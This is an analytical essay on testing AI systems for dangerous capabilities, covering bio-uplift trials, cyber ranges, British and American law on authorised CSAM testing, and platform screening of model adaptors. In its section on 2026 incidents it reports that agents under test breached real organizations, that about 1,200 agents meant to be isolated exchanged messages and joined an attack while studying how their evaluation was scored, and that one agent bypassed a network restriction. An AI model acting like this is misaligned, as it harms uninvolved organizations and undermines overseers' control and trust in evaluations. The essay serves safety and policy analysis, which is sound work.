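A trial with AAV can't show how much harder or easier it would be to make a dangerous virus. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, join the steps together, avoid infecting themselves, and find out whether the result was harmful. Chatbots may help either more or less with some of these steps than with those in the trial.

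The average effect may also be a poor measure of the risk. A malicious group would not pick a novice at random, and it might have months rather than eight weeks. If chatbots greatly help a few capable people and no one else, the average effect will be modest even though the risk rises considerably. Hong and colleagues found no subgroup that benefited more, but they could only check this for the task of growing cells, because too few people completed the harder tasks.

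Question sets, like stand-ins for imagery, can be partly checked. Biologists could run trials on several harmless organisms and see whether the scores predict the results.

### Practice networks

Cyberattack tests can be much more realistic than weapons tests. The simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text shows that the attack worked, so testers don't have to judge whether the model's plan is plausible. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

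These exercises test single skills, while a real attack links many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without touching anyone else's computers. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

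In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

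Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but not to measure small improvements. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress.

A range can also overstate or understate the danger a model poses. A simulated network has no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for easily detected attacks unless its builders add them. The institute's model had also been "explicitly directed and given network access" to attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, so the test is weak evidence of what the model would do unasked. The test could understate the danger because a criminal may have more than ten attempts, a larger computing budget and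 better tools. Once a model has completed every range, testers have to build harder ones to find out how much further its abilities go.

### Tests that reached real organizations

In 2026, models under test at two companies got into the systems of organizations that had not agreed to be targets.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

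OpenAI's case was larger. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. This is a problem for the test as well as for Hugging Face, since a score is much less informative if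 the agents were studying how it was calculated.

The models had no authorization to enter these systems, but it isn't clear whether anyone at the companies committed a crime. American and British hacking laws depend on what a person intended or knew, and a tester who believed the practice network was isolated did not intend to enter someone else's. That argument may weaken as incidents accumulate, because testers now know that the isolation can fail.

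The incidents also show that making these tests realistic can conflict with keeping them contained. A model needs working tools and a network to show what it can do, and a more realistic environment usually has more connections that could lead outside. If testers cut every connection, some of the abilities they want to measure may never appear.

### How the companies changed their testing

The companies responded partly by testing less. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI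 stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses limit the damage a test can do, but they also delay the evidence it was meant to provide. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Other laboratories can't copy or check these measures while they remain secret.

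To avoid a repeat, a tester would have to check the network boundary before each run, watch for outside connections during it, and have a way to stop every agent at once. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, which suggests that monitoring deserves as much attention as isolation.

### What internal evidence could add

Suriyakumar and colleagues call non-generative evaluation "complementary" in fields where testers are allowed to prompt the model, including bioweapons and cyberattack knowledge. They expect it to reduce how much harmful output people have to read. Gaussian probing would first have to be adapted for language models, which start from text rather than random noise.

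Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model may be most practical as a way to decide which models to test. A hosting platform can't run a 20-hour attack simulation on every upload, but it could look for signs of training on malware and send only the suspicious models to a cyber range. False positives would matter much less here than in screening for CSAM, because the platform could lawfully test a flagged model directly and clear it if it was harmless.

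In the nuclear field, cleared staff could train a classifier on a model's activations inside a secure facility and release only the classifier. A company could then check later versions of the same model without seeing the classified examples. Before release, officials would have to confirm that the classifier's parameters revealed nothing secret. In biology, even a reliable internal measure of a model's hazardous knowledge would not show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a lab.

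For cyberattacks, a cyber range already gives better evidence of capability than any internal measure is likely to, because success depends on tools, time and repeated attempts as well as the model's knowledge. Internal monitoring might be more useful for safety during the test, if it could detect that an agent was about to leave the permitted network. It would have to work quickly and on behaviour that nobody had anticipated. It might also raise false alarms, since the deception classifiers in the sandbagging contest responded to harmless habits too. Monitoring network traffic is simpler and would probably come first.

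Researchers could also use cyber ranges to learn how far to trust internal evidence in general. A blind auditor would predict from that evidence which fine-tuned models would complete a range, and the researchers could lawfully run the models to check.

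## Should the law let selected testers run the prohibited test?

A cyber range lets testers lawfully carry out a real attack. For CSAM, the nearest equivalent would be a law that lets selected people generate the images to find out whether a model can. Britain passed such a law in 2026, although it appears that nobody can rely on it yet. The United States has no such federal law.

### The British testing defence

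The British bill would originally have let the Secretary of State authorise tests of image generators made for CSAM, and the keeping of information in connection with those tests. In November 2025 the government replaced this power with a broader one, as the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore has one testing defence, in sections 111 and 112, which covers image generators and several other kinds of material.

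Section 111(1) lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. Under section 111(2), a test can have either of two purposes:

- to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology for creating prohibited material;
- to find out whether anyone could use the technology to create it.

The first purpose applies to a suspect adaptor and the second to a general-purpose generator. The defence can extend to anything a tester does "in the course of, or in connection with" the test. Regulations could therefore protect someone who prompts a model for an abuse image, or someone who creates an illegal latent state while running Gaussian probing. They could probably also protect a tester who keeps real abuse images for comparison, because possession is among the listed offences.

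Section 112(2) lists the offences for England and Wales. Subsections (3) and (4) do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Material | Offences on the list for England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Photographs of child abuse and images that look like photographs | Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1(1)(a)–(c); Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160(1) |
| Drawings and other prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 |
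| Image generators made for CSAM | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 46A |
| Advice on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015, s. 69 |
| Extreme pornography, and pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, ss. 63 and 67A |
| Intimate images of adults | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss. 66B(1), 66E(1) and 66F(1)–(2) |
| Obscene publications and indecent messages | Obscene Publications Act 1959, s. 2; Communications Act 2003, s. 127(1) |

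The list goes beyond pictures, so the government could authorise tests of chatbots as well as image generators. The Home Office minister's letter, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), lists advice on grooming techniques as one example of what testers could look for. The list leaves out at least one relevant offence, that of possessing or publishing realistic pornography in which somebody is, or pretends to be, under 16. Section 107 of the same Act creates this offence, which is not yet in force, and section 112(5) lets the Secretary of State add it to the list.

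### Who may test, and under what conditions

The Act places no limit on whom the Secretary of State may authorise, so a university laboratory isn't excluded. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. According to the memorandum, officials in the Home Office or another department could also be authorised, which would make the UK AI Security Institute an obvious candidate. Section 111 doesn't require the government to publish the names of the testers.

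The Act sets no rules on how long a tester may keep an image, where they must store it or who may look at it. Section 111(4) allows the regulations to set conditions, or to let the Secretary of State set them for each tester. The regulations may also provide for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, charging fees and punishing breaches with a fine. Lord Hanson told the Lords that testing would be subject to "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but the Act only permits such safeguards and doesn't require them. The government has said that a group of experts in AI and child safety will help design wellbeing support for the researchers and protections against leaks.

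The consequences for an authorised tester who breaks the conditions are not settled. The regulations could withdraw the defence, which would expose the tester to prosecution for making the images, or keep the defence and impose only a fine. In its memorandum, the Home Office wanted the option of fining testers who fail substantially to comply, but it had not decided whether it would need fines.

Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, but it does not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office describes these as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and argues that it may need to make or change them quickly. The need for speed is a good reason to let officials set technical conditions, but a weaker reason to keep Parliament out of choosing testers. Those chosen may lawfully make abuse images, and a few weeks' delay in choosing them would rarely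 matter.

### In force, but not yet usable

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to create defences but do not create any themselves. As of early October, the government appears to have made no regulations under section 111 and authorised nobody. A British developer who runs the direct test today is therefore in the same legal position as before the Act.

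If the government brings the new offence on image generators into force before it makes the testing regulations, people who inspect suspect adaptors will face an extra offence without the defence meant for them. Most would have to rely on the general defence for preventing or investigating crime. The offence has separate defences for the intelligence agencies and for the communications regulator, Ofcom, and anyone who assists it with its online safety functions. A laboratory that Ofcom engaged for this work could therefore hold a suspect adaptor without a section 111 authorisation.

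Even a complete British scheme would be of limited use to the largest developers, most of which are American, because a British authorisation is a defence only to British offences. An American company could set up a testing team in London, but its staff would still need to consider American law, especially if they sent an image or a latent state to a server in the United States.

### No federal defence in the United States

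Federal law has no defence for people who generate CSAM to test a model. Arkansas's law on AI-generated abuse material has an exception for testing, but a state can't waive a federal offence. A laboratory that complies with the Arkansas exception could still face federal charges for producing the same image.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has argued for a narrow federal safe harbour for this kind of testing. She compares it with the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research. People who look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems may break federal hacking law even if they only want the weaknesses fixed. The 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge them when they test in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't protect people who claim to be researchers but use the flaws they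 find for extortion.

The comparison supports the idea that the law can distinguish testers from offenders who do outwardly similar things, but it also shows the limits of protection by policy alone. The 2022 policy guides prosecutors' discretion and doesn't change the offence. A later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. Those limits would matter more for CSAM, where the charges are so serious that a company's lawyers may well insist on a statute.

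A security researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw without damaging anything, whereas the direct test succeeds only if the model produces the prohibited image. A safe harbour for CSAM testing would therefore need detailed rules on how many images testers may make and what they must do with them, as well as a general requirement of good faith.

### What the SAFE AI Act would do

Senator Mark Warner introduced the SAFE AI Act (S. 5057) in July 2026. The bill, the US Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 90 days to start developing performance benchmarks for preventing abusive content, including synthetic CSAM, and 180 days to set up a voluntary test programme for companies that supply AI models. Federal agencies could not buy or use a model that fell short of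 the institute's standard on such content, or one that a federal court had found to have generated child pornography.

The bill has no defence or immunity for people who generate CSAM during a test, and it doesn't authorise the institute or anyone else to do so. Unless Congress also changed the criminal law, the programme would have to rely on lawful stand-ins or on methods that generate no output. It could still give developers a common set of lawful tests, which they currently lack, but it wouldn't measure how well those tests predict whether a model can generate CSAM.

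Another part of the bill could make independent testing riskier. Section 2(f) would prohibit people from making or offering products designed and promoted to bypass the technical controls that stop a publicly released model from generating child pornography. It has no exception for research. A company's private red-teaming software would probably fall outside the ban because nobody promotes or markets it. An academic who publishes a tool for testing safeguards, and describes it as a way to defeat them, would be at greater risk. A developer whose controls the tool subverts could sue, and the court could award $50,000 in statutory damages, or three times as much for a repeat violation within three years. The court could reduce the award only if the person didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that they were breaking the law, which would be hard for a researcher to claim about a tool built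 for this purpose.

The bill also appears to let victims sue a developer that failed to use "sufficiently robust" controls. Developers would then have a stronger reason to check their controls, but the most direct check would still be illegal.

### How Grok changed the debate

In the winter of 2025–26, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok let people create and share sexualised deepfakes of women and children using simple text prompts (AFP, *UK to make tech firms remove abusive images within 48 hours*, 2026). In a House of Lords debate on 2 March (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026), Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that people had used Grok to make at least 23,000 images featuring children. She also said the risk had been reported as early as July 2025.

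The episode exposed a gap in British regulation. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), Ofcom had explained that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images a chatbot generates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another. Ofcom could investigate this case because the chatbot was built into a social media platform. On 16 February the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbot providers.

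The government announced the British testing defence in November, before the outcry over Grok. The outcry mainly shifted the argument from whether companies may test to whether they must. Kidron called the defence "permission, not obligation". Lord Russell of Liverpool, who supported her, said that companies "know what they are doing" and are aware of what they allow. If he is right, letting companies run more tests would achieve little, because they already know about the problem. The defence helps only companies that want to find out what their models can do but are held back by the law.

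The episode is also weaker evidence for authorised generation than it may seem. Developers could have found much of the problem lawfully by asking the tool to undress photographs of adult volunteers who had agreed to the test. If it had done so readily, the company would have had good reason to withdraw the feature until it had better safeguards. This test would not have shown whether a separate safeguard for children worked. But a company that skips an easy, legal test probably would not run a harder one just because the law allowed it.

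### The case for authorised generation

Supporters of the defence point out that offenders, who ignore the law, can try a new model on the day it comes out and share what works, while the developer has to guess what it can produce. This is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself show that the developer should generate the same images. Investigators can learn which models offenders use from seized material and offenders' trading forums. That evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and an open-weight model can't be recalled.

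A stronger argument is that nobody can calibrate the lawful substitutes without running the direct test on the same models. But this supports only a fairly small programme, because once an authorised body had calibrated a substitute, other developers could use it without generating anything. Someone would have to repeat the calibration from time to time as models changed.

The Home Office's memorandum argues that developers can't tell when safeguards fail or verify that a change has worked. This is partly true. A developer of a hosted service can lawfully test some safeguards separately, for instance by sending requests to a prompt filter that is disconnected from the generator. But filters can miss a request, and the developer then needs to know what the model would have produced and whether the output classifier would have stopped it. For an open-weight model, the capabilities of the model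 itself matter most.

The number of images a test would create depends on what the tester wants to learn. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can produce CSAM can stop at the first success, so the test creates at most one abuse image. Calibrating a stand-in requires more images because it compares success rates. If the tester stops after k successes, the standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√k of the rate itself, at least when successes are rare. Ten successes give an error of about a third of the rate, and a hundred give about a tenth. Calibrating a stand-in on 20 models with ten successes each would create up to 200 abuse images, compared with the thousands that Internet Watch Foundation analysts already assess each year.

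### The case against

The most basic objection is that every successful test makes a new abuse image. People who think making such an image is wrong whatever the purpose will object even if the tests make only a few. Supporters can reply that the test images would never circulate, and that finding a dangerous model before release may prevent far more images than the test creates. This reply is strong if the developer acts on the result, but much weaker if the developer releases the model anyway or if a lawful test would have led to the same decision.

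Survivors have a particular interest in this question, because a model may reproduce the face or body of someone whose abuse images were in its training data. The government's announcement doesn't quote any survivors. It quotes Kerry Smith, the chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, who says AI tools have made it possible for survivors to be "victimised all over again with just a few clicks". She was describing what criminals do, and she welcomed the testing defence. But a tester's image of a survivor could feel like another violation to that person even if only a machine processed it. The government could ask survivors' groups whether they would accept such tests before it writes the regulations.

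The risk to real children depends partly on how the test is run. A tester can avoid uploading any child's photograph or asking for a named person, though a likeness from the training data may still appear. Generating more pictures would do the most harm and add the least information with adaptors that investigators believe were made to depict identified victims, since the purpose of those adaptors is already fairly clear. The law could reasonably forbid the direct test on them and allow only methods that decode no image.

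The work may also traumatise testers, and automatic scoring can't replace all of it. Hotlines and police units already have staff who do this kind of work and receive psychological support. An AI company that joined the scheme would have to build that support from nothing, and its engineers did not take their jobs expecting to see abuse images.

The images and the prompts that produced them could also leak. Both would be valuable to offenders, and the prompts might be more dangerous because anyone could reuse them. Testers can reduce this risk by working on isolated computers and destroying the outputs soon after scoring. However, the incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into real organizations, show that even leading AI companies sometimes fail to keep a test contained. An image generator has no tools to break out, but a careless employee or an intruder could still copy the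 files.

The final objection is that an offender might claim to be a tester. Under an open good-faith defence, anyone caught with generated images could say they were doing research, and prosecutors would have to deal with the claim afterwards. The British scheme largely avoids this because the defence covers only people the government has authorised in advance. Somebody inside an authorised organisation could still misuse their access, so the organisation would need to log each run and have a second person approve it.

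Advance authorisation has drawbacks too. It favours large companies and established charities, and a government may be slow to authorise researchers whose findings could embarrass it or a company it works with. The open security-research model, by contrast, allows an unknown outsider to find a flaw that everyone else missed. I still think advance authorisation is better for CSAM, because a false claim of good faith could conceal the abuse of real children, and because outsiders can contribute methods without generating images themselves.

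### Should testing be compulsory?

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the defence but said testing should be mandatory so that child safety becomes part of product design, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Some in Parliament have also called for mandatory checks. Kidron's Amendment 209 would have required providers of online services to assess the risk of people using their services to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Companies not covered by the Online Safety Act could have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

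According to Kidron, the government had already told the Lords that such amendments would impose an "unmanageable and unnecessary" burden. Ministers have also declined to commit themselves in written answers. When a member of Parliament asked about making the guidance by Thorn and the AI Security Institute compulsory for developers, the AI minister, Narayan, replied that "no option is off the table" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave the same reply twelve days later to a question about mandatory testing for CSAM (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

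On 18 March the Lords backed a broader proposal that would have required AI chatbot companies to assess and reduce risks, with up to five years' imprisonment for breaches. The government preferred a different approach, according to *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (Figueiredo, 2026). Sections 111 and 112 as enacted do not require anyone to test. In October the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, was still calling for binding legislation to make companies develop safer models, according to The Free Press Journal.

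Companies have reasons not to use a voluntary defence. Testing costs money, and a bad result is awkward to ignore. Lord Pannick told the Lords that a legal duty to assess the risk would greatly help parents who sued a provider for damages. A company that tested voluntarily and released the model despite a bad result would also give these parents useful evidence, so its lawyers might prefer that it did not test. Requiring every company to assess the risk would remove the advantage of not knowing about it.

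But the law can require developers to assess the risk without requiring them to generate CSAM. Amendment 209 would have left the method open, so a provider could have audited its training data, run component tests and checked its filters. If the law instead required every developer to run the direct test, hundreds of companies, including small ones with poor security and no trained reviewers, might have to make abuse images. It would make more sense to require a lawful assessment from every developer and have an authorised body run the direct test on the few models where the result would affect a decision.

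### Police, hotlines and automatic deletion

In the United States, police are the obvious choice to run tests that generate CSAM, because the law already lets them. They have secure storage and trained staff but often lack the means to test advanced models. A developer may also hesitate to hand an unreleased model to people who could prosecute it. A formal agreement on how police may use the results could help, but police can hardly promise to ignore evidence of a serious crime.

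A hotline could be a better place to run the test. Its analysts know the legal categories and can recognise known victims, and companies already work with it. American hotlines would need a change in the law before they could generate abuse images. The British government has named the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible authorised tester. The foundation would still need engineers and powerful computers, and the developer would have to supply the model or give the foundation special access to it. Public confidence could also suffer if a charity known for removing abuse images started making them.

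Alternatively, the developer could run the test with software that scores each output and deletes it before anyone can look. This protects staff and reduces the risk of leaks, but the developer would still need a legal defence for making the images. The result would also depend on a classifier that nobody can check against the deleted images. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 2% of other pictures. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are abuse images, it will flag about 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be about 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

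If the classifier's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Let q be the share of outputs flagged, s the share of abuse images that the classifier recognises and f its false positive rate. The estimated true rate is

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.01. But s and f may change with each new model, because that model's pictures are new to the classifier. A small error matters a lot when abuse images are rare. If the real false positive rate were 2.5% and the tester assumed 2%, a model that produced no abuse images would appear to produce them about 0.6% of the time. Trained analysts would therefore need to check a sample of outputs before the software deletes them. Automatic deletion can greatly reduce how many images people see, but it can't reduce the number to zero without making the result unreliable.

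### Running outsiders' methods inside an authorised body

Researchers can also send their software to an authorised body, which runs it on the prohibited material and returns only the scores. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on CSAM adaptors this way, without holding the files. Researchers could use the same arrangement to calibrate stand-ins. They would publish predictions for a set of models, and the authorised body would then release the success rates from the direct test, without the prompts or images.

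Under this arrangement, very few organisations make or hold abuse images, but many people can still contribute ideas. It also guards against developers assessing their own models. Its main weakness is that outsiders must trust labels and measurements they can't inspect, as readers of the Gaussian probing study already do. A second authorised body could repeat some of the tests, ideally with its own staff and classifier, and publish how often its results differed from the first body's.

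The authorised body would need enough computing power and staff time to make this practical. It would also have to inspect the software before running it, since a program that returns scores could also return information about the images. And it would need a fair way to decide whose methods to run first, because in a country with one or two authorised testers, their refusal would end a project.

The British regulations could allow all of this. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State authorise a hotline or a government institute and attach conditions, which could include accepting outside methods and publishing error rates. In the United States, Congress would have to authorise a named body to generate the images. The SAFE AI Act's voluntary test programme could be a suitable place for this authority, but the bill would need a provision granting it.

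## What may a platform or regulator do with such a result?

A hosting platform that runs Gaussian probing on a new adaptor gets either a flag or a clear result. A flag means that the adaptor changes its base model much as known CSAM adaptors do. It doesn't show what the adaptor would produce, who trained it or what they intended. The uploader may have copied someone else's file without knowing what it was trained on.

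### Specialization and capability

Platforms such as Hugging Face generally prohibit models that can produce CSAM, although Kale and colleagues note that enforcement varies. A platform can't use Gaussian probing to enforce a rule about what a model can produce, because the method tests for specialization. As Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, what counts as harmful also depends on what a platform will tolerate. A platform might accept some tendency towards adult content but none towards content involving minors.

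A flag is only indirect evidence of capability, since an adaptor trained on CSAM may barely work. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence against capability, since people can combine harmless adaptors, merge models or use a capable base model.

Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) reviews companies' progress on the Safety by Design commitments, mostly from their own accounts. It notes that researchers have confirmed that one popular family of base models can produce CSAM. The hosting platform Civitai had not yet added safeguards to all the models of this kind on its site. Someone who downloads a harmless adaptor for such a base model can already produce CSAM with the base model alone. Screening adaptors would therefore not help much, and a platform that wanted to ban the capability would have to start with the base models.

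A platform that publishes a file because the test didn't flag it shouldn't label the file as safe. Evidence of specialization is enough to justify removal, since a platform has good reason to refuse an adaptor trained on abuse images even if the adaptor barely works. A report to the police needs evidence about a person, which has to come from account records and not from the weights. A regulator who compares platforms by their number of flags learns little about how many capable models each one hosts.

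When the only concern is what a model can do, a different response may be appropriate. Civitai restricts some models to use on its own servers, where it can filter requests and outputs. This makes sense for a general-purpose model that people might misuse, but much less sense for an adaptor that somebody probably trained on CSAM, because the platform would be running the adaptor itself.

### How many flags are right?

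Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are CSAM adaptors. This prevalence of one in 1,000 is an assumption for the sake of the example, and no measured figure appears to be public. If π is the prevalence, s the share of harmful adaptors that the test catches and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table assumes that the first test catches every harmful adaptor and has a false positive rate of either 1% or 4.21%. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured the higher rate on ordinary adaptors for their largest base model. The platform then runs a second test, also hypothetical, on the flagged files only. This test catches 90% of harmful adaptors and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

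| | First test has 1% false positives | First test has 4.21% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful adaptors flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless adaptors flagged | 999 | 4,206 |
| Total flags | 1,099 | 4,306 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Harmful adaptors flagged by both tests | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless adaptors flagged by both tests | 50 | 210 |
| Share of double flags that are right | 64% | 30% |

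Even at the lower error rate, about ten in eleven flags from the first test are wrong. That share depends heavily on the assumed prevalence of harmful adaptors. With a 1% false positive rate, about half the flags would be right if 1,000 of the adaptors were harmful, but only 1% would be right if ten were. Prevalence could differ greatly between platforms, so the same flag could justify different actions on each.

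The second test helps a lot, but it misses ten of the harmful adaptors. It helps much less if the two tests make the same mistakes. For example, both might respond to the same harmless feature. If the second test wrongly flags half of the harmless adaptors that the first one flagged, about 500 harmless adaptors remain flagged, and only 15% of the adaptors flagged by both tests are harmful. A platform can check for shared errors lawfully by running both tests on harmless adaptors and counting how often both flag the same one. Two methods that analyse the same weights seem more likely to share errors than a method that analyses weights and one that looks at the uploader's other files.

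The platform can also require a higher score before it flags an adaptor. Suriyakumar and colleagues assign each adaptor to the highest-scoring of three classes. For the largest base model, CSAM adaptors made up roughly 7% of the files in their study, against 0.1% in the example. A rule suited to their mixture will probably flag too many files in the example. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss some CSAM adaptors.

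Assuming the test misses nothing has little effect on the share of flags that are correct, but it matters for the files that pass. If the test caught only 85% of harmful adaptors, which the smallest sample in the study can't rule out, 15 out of 100 would get through. Only about one in 6,600 cleared files would be harmful, but people could download and copy each of those 15 without limit.

A large host could reach numbers like these quickly. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models of all kinds in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026).

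### The difficulty of confirming a flag

Moderators can check a flagged picture by looking at it. OpenAI has released a classifier that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse. In tests on images from live services, human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as previously unknown child sexual abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. OpenAI says people must still review the results, and it gives access only to vetted organisations, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*.

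Checking a flagged adaptor directly, as a moderator would check a flagged picture by looking at it, means prompting the model, which the moderator usually can't do lawfully. The moderator can only collect further indirect evidence, such as the file's name, description and tags, any training record, and the sample pictures the uploader chose to show. A careful offender can make all of these look innocent.

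Civitai's reporting rules have the same problem. According to Thorn, a user who reports a problematic model must supply evidence that the model itself generated the content. This is a reasonable way to prevent malicious reports about most kinds of content, but for CSAM it could encourage a well-meaning user to generate or keep an illegal image. A platform could avoid this by accepting reports about suspicious descriptions or trading activity without asking for an example.

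Someone with legal authority to run the direct test could confirm a flag. In the United States, that means the police. Stability AI has committed to work with law enforcement agencies where possible, so that it can test its models legally before hosting them. But a police unit that lacks the staff to test a few models can't test a thousand a month, so the platform would have to narrow the list first.

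### Matching the action to the evidence

Zewe suggests that a hosting platform could use Gaussian probing to flag and quickly remove unsafe models, or to prevent people from uploading them. At the error rates in the example, it would make more sense to start with a step that is easy to reverse and remove a model only on stronger evidence.

| What the platform knows | What it can reasonably do | What it should avoid |
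|---|---|---|
| The first test flagged a new upload | Hold the file before publication and run a second test | Accusing or suspending the uploader |
| A second, largely independent test agrees, or the description or account history is also suspicious | Keep the file offline and refer it to an authorised body | Deleting evidence that the body may need |
| An authorised body confirmed the flag, or the file exactly matches one on a verified list of CSAM models | Remove all copies, block new uploads and report the uploader | Leaving copies on linked services |
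| The test found nothing | Publish under the ordinary rules | Describing the file as safe |

A hold works best before publication, because taking an adaptor down doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded. It also needs a time limit, since an indefinite hold has the same effect as removal without anyone having decided to remove the file. Once the new offence is in force in Britain, platforms will have another reason to decide quickly, because the file they are holding may be illegal to possess.

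A platform that can't investigate flagged files has a strong argument for refusing to host them. In the example, automatic removal would stop 100 files that could each produce any number of abuse images. It would also wrongly take down 999 harmless adaptors, but these are only 1% of the harmless uploads, and most would be hobby projects. This is a very weak argument for reporting the uploaders to the police, because a harmless uploader would then face criminal suspicion rather than the loss of a file. The platform can treat the two decisions separately and decline a file without accusing anyone.

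Premature reports also use up other people's time. Amazon retracted a million reports of matches that it had submitted before anyone checked them. A single flag on a file of weights hardly amounts to the knowledge of CSAM that triggers an American company's duty to report. A useful report about an adaptor would include the file's hash, the account details, the sample pictures and the error rates of the tests that flagged it.

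### What hosting platforms do now

Kale and colleagues describe the industry's approach to harmful models as mainly reactive, because platforms remove models after somebody flags them instead of evaluating them first. Civitai's account of its practice up to April 2025 fits this description. According to Thorn, Civitai uses software to check models' metadata, tags, filenames and sample images for signs of minors, and also relies on human moderators and user reports. When moderators identify a problematic model, Civitai adds its hash to a list that blocks new uploads of the same file, and searches daily for copies already on the site.

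Since joining the commitments, Civitai had received 13,156 user reports about models that might break the child-safety rules. It had removed 282 models that it found could produce CSAM or other sexual exploitation of children, and had restored 15 of them with safeguards added. Several people can report the same model, so these figures don't show how many reports were wrong. The 15 restorations weren't successful appeals, because Civitai had changed the models first.

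Civitai did not yet assess newly uploaded models before hosting them, and acknowledged that this could delay detection. It was researching a system that would run models on a fixed set of prompts and automatically scan the outputs, and hoped to launch a trial version later in 2025. Such a system could lawfully test for many kinds of content, but using it to prompt models for sexual images of children would mean running the direct test on a very large scale.

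Another company in the same programme offers image-generation software and blocks uploads that match Thorn's list of models verified as optimised for CSAM. The matching produces hardly any false alarms.

Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found few safeguards against it. The researchers asked nine models behind prominent image-editing apps on the site to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Only 3% of the apps they audited showed any evidence of checking outputs. In August, the group added that it had built a prototype to test automatically whether an app can produce such images, and had run it on the site.

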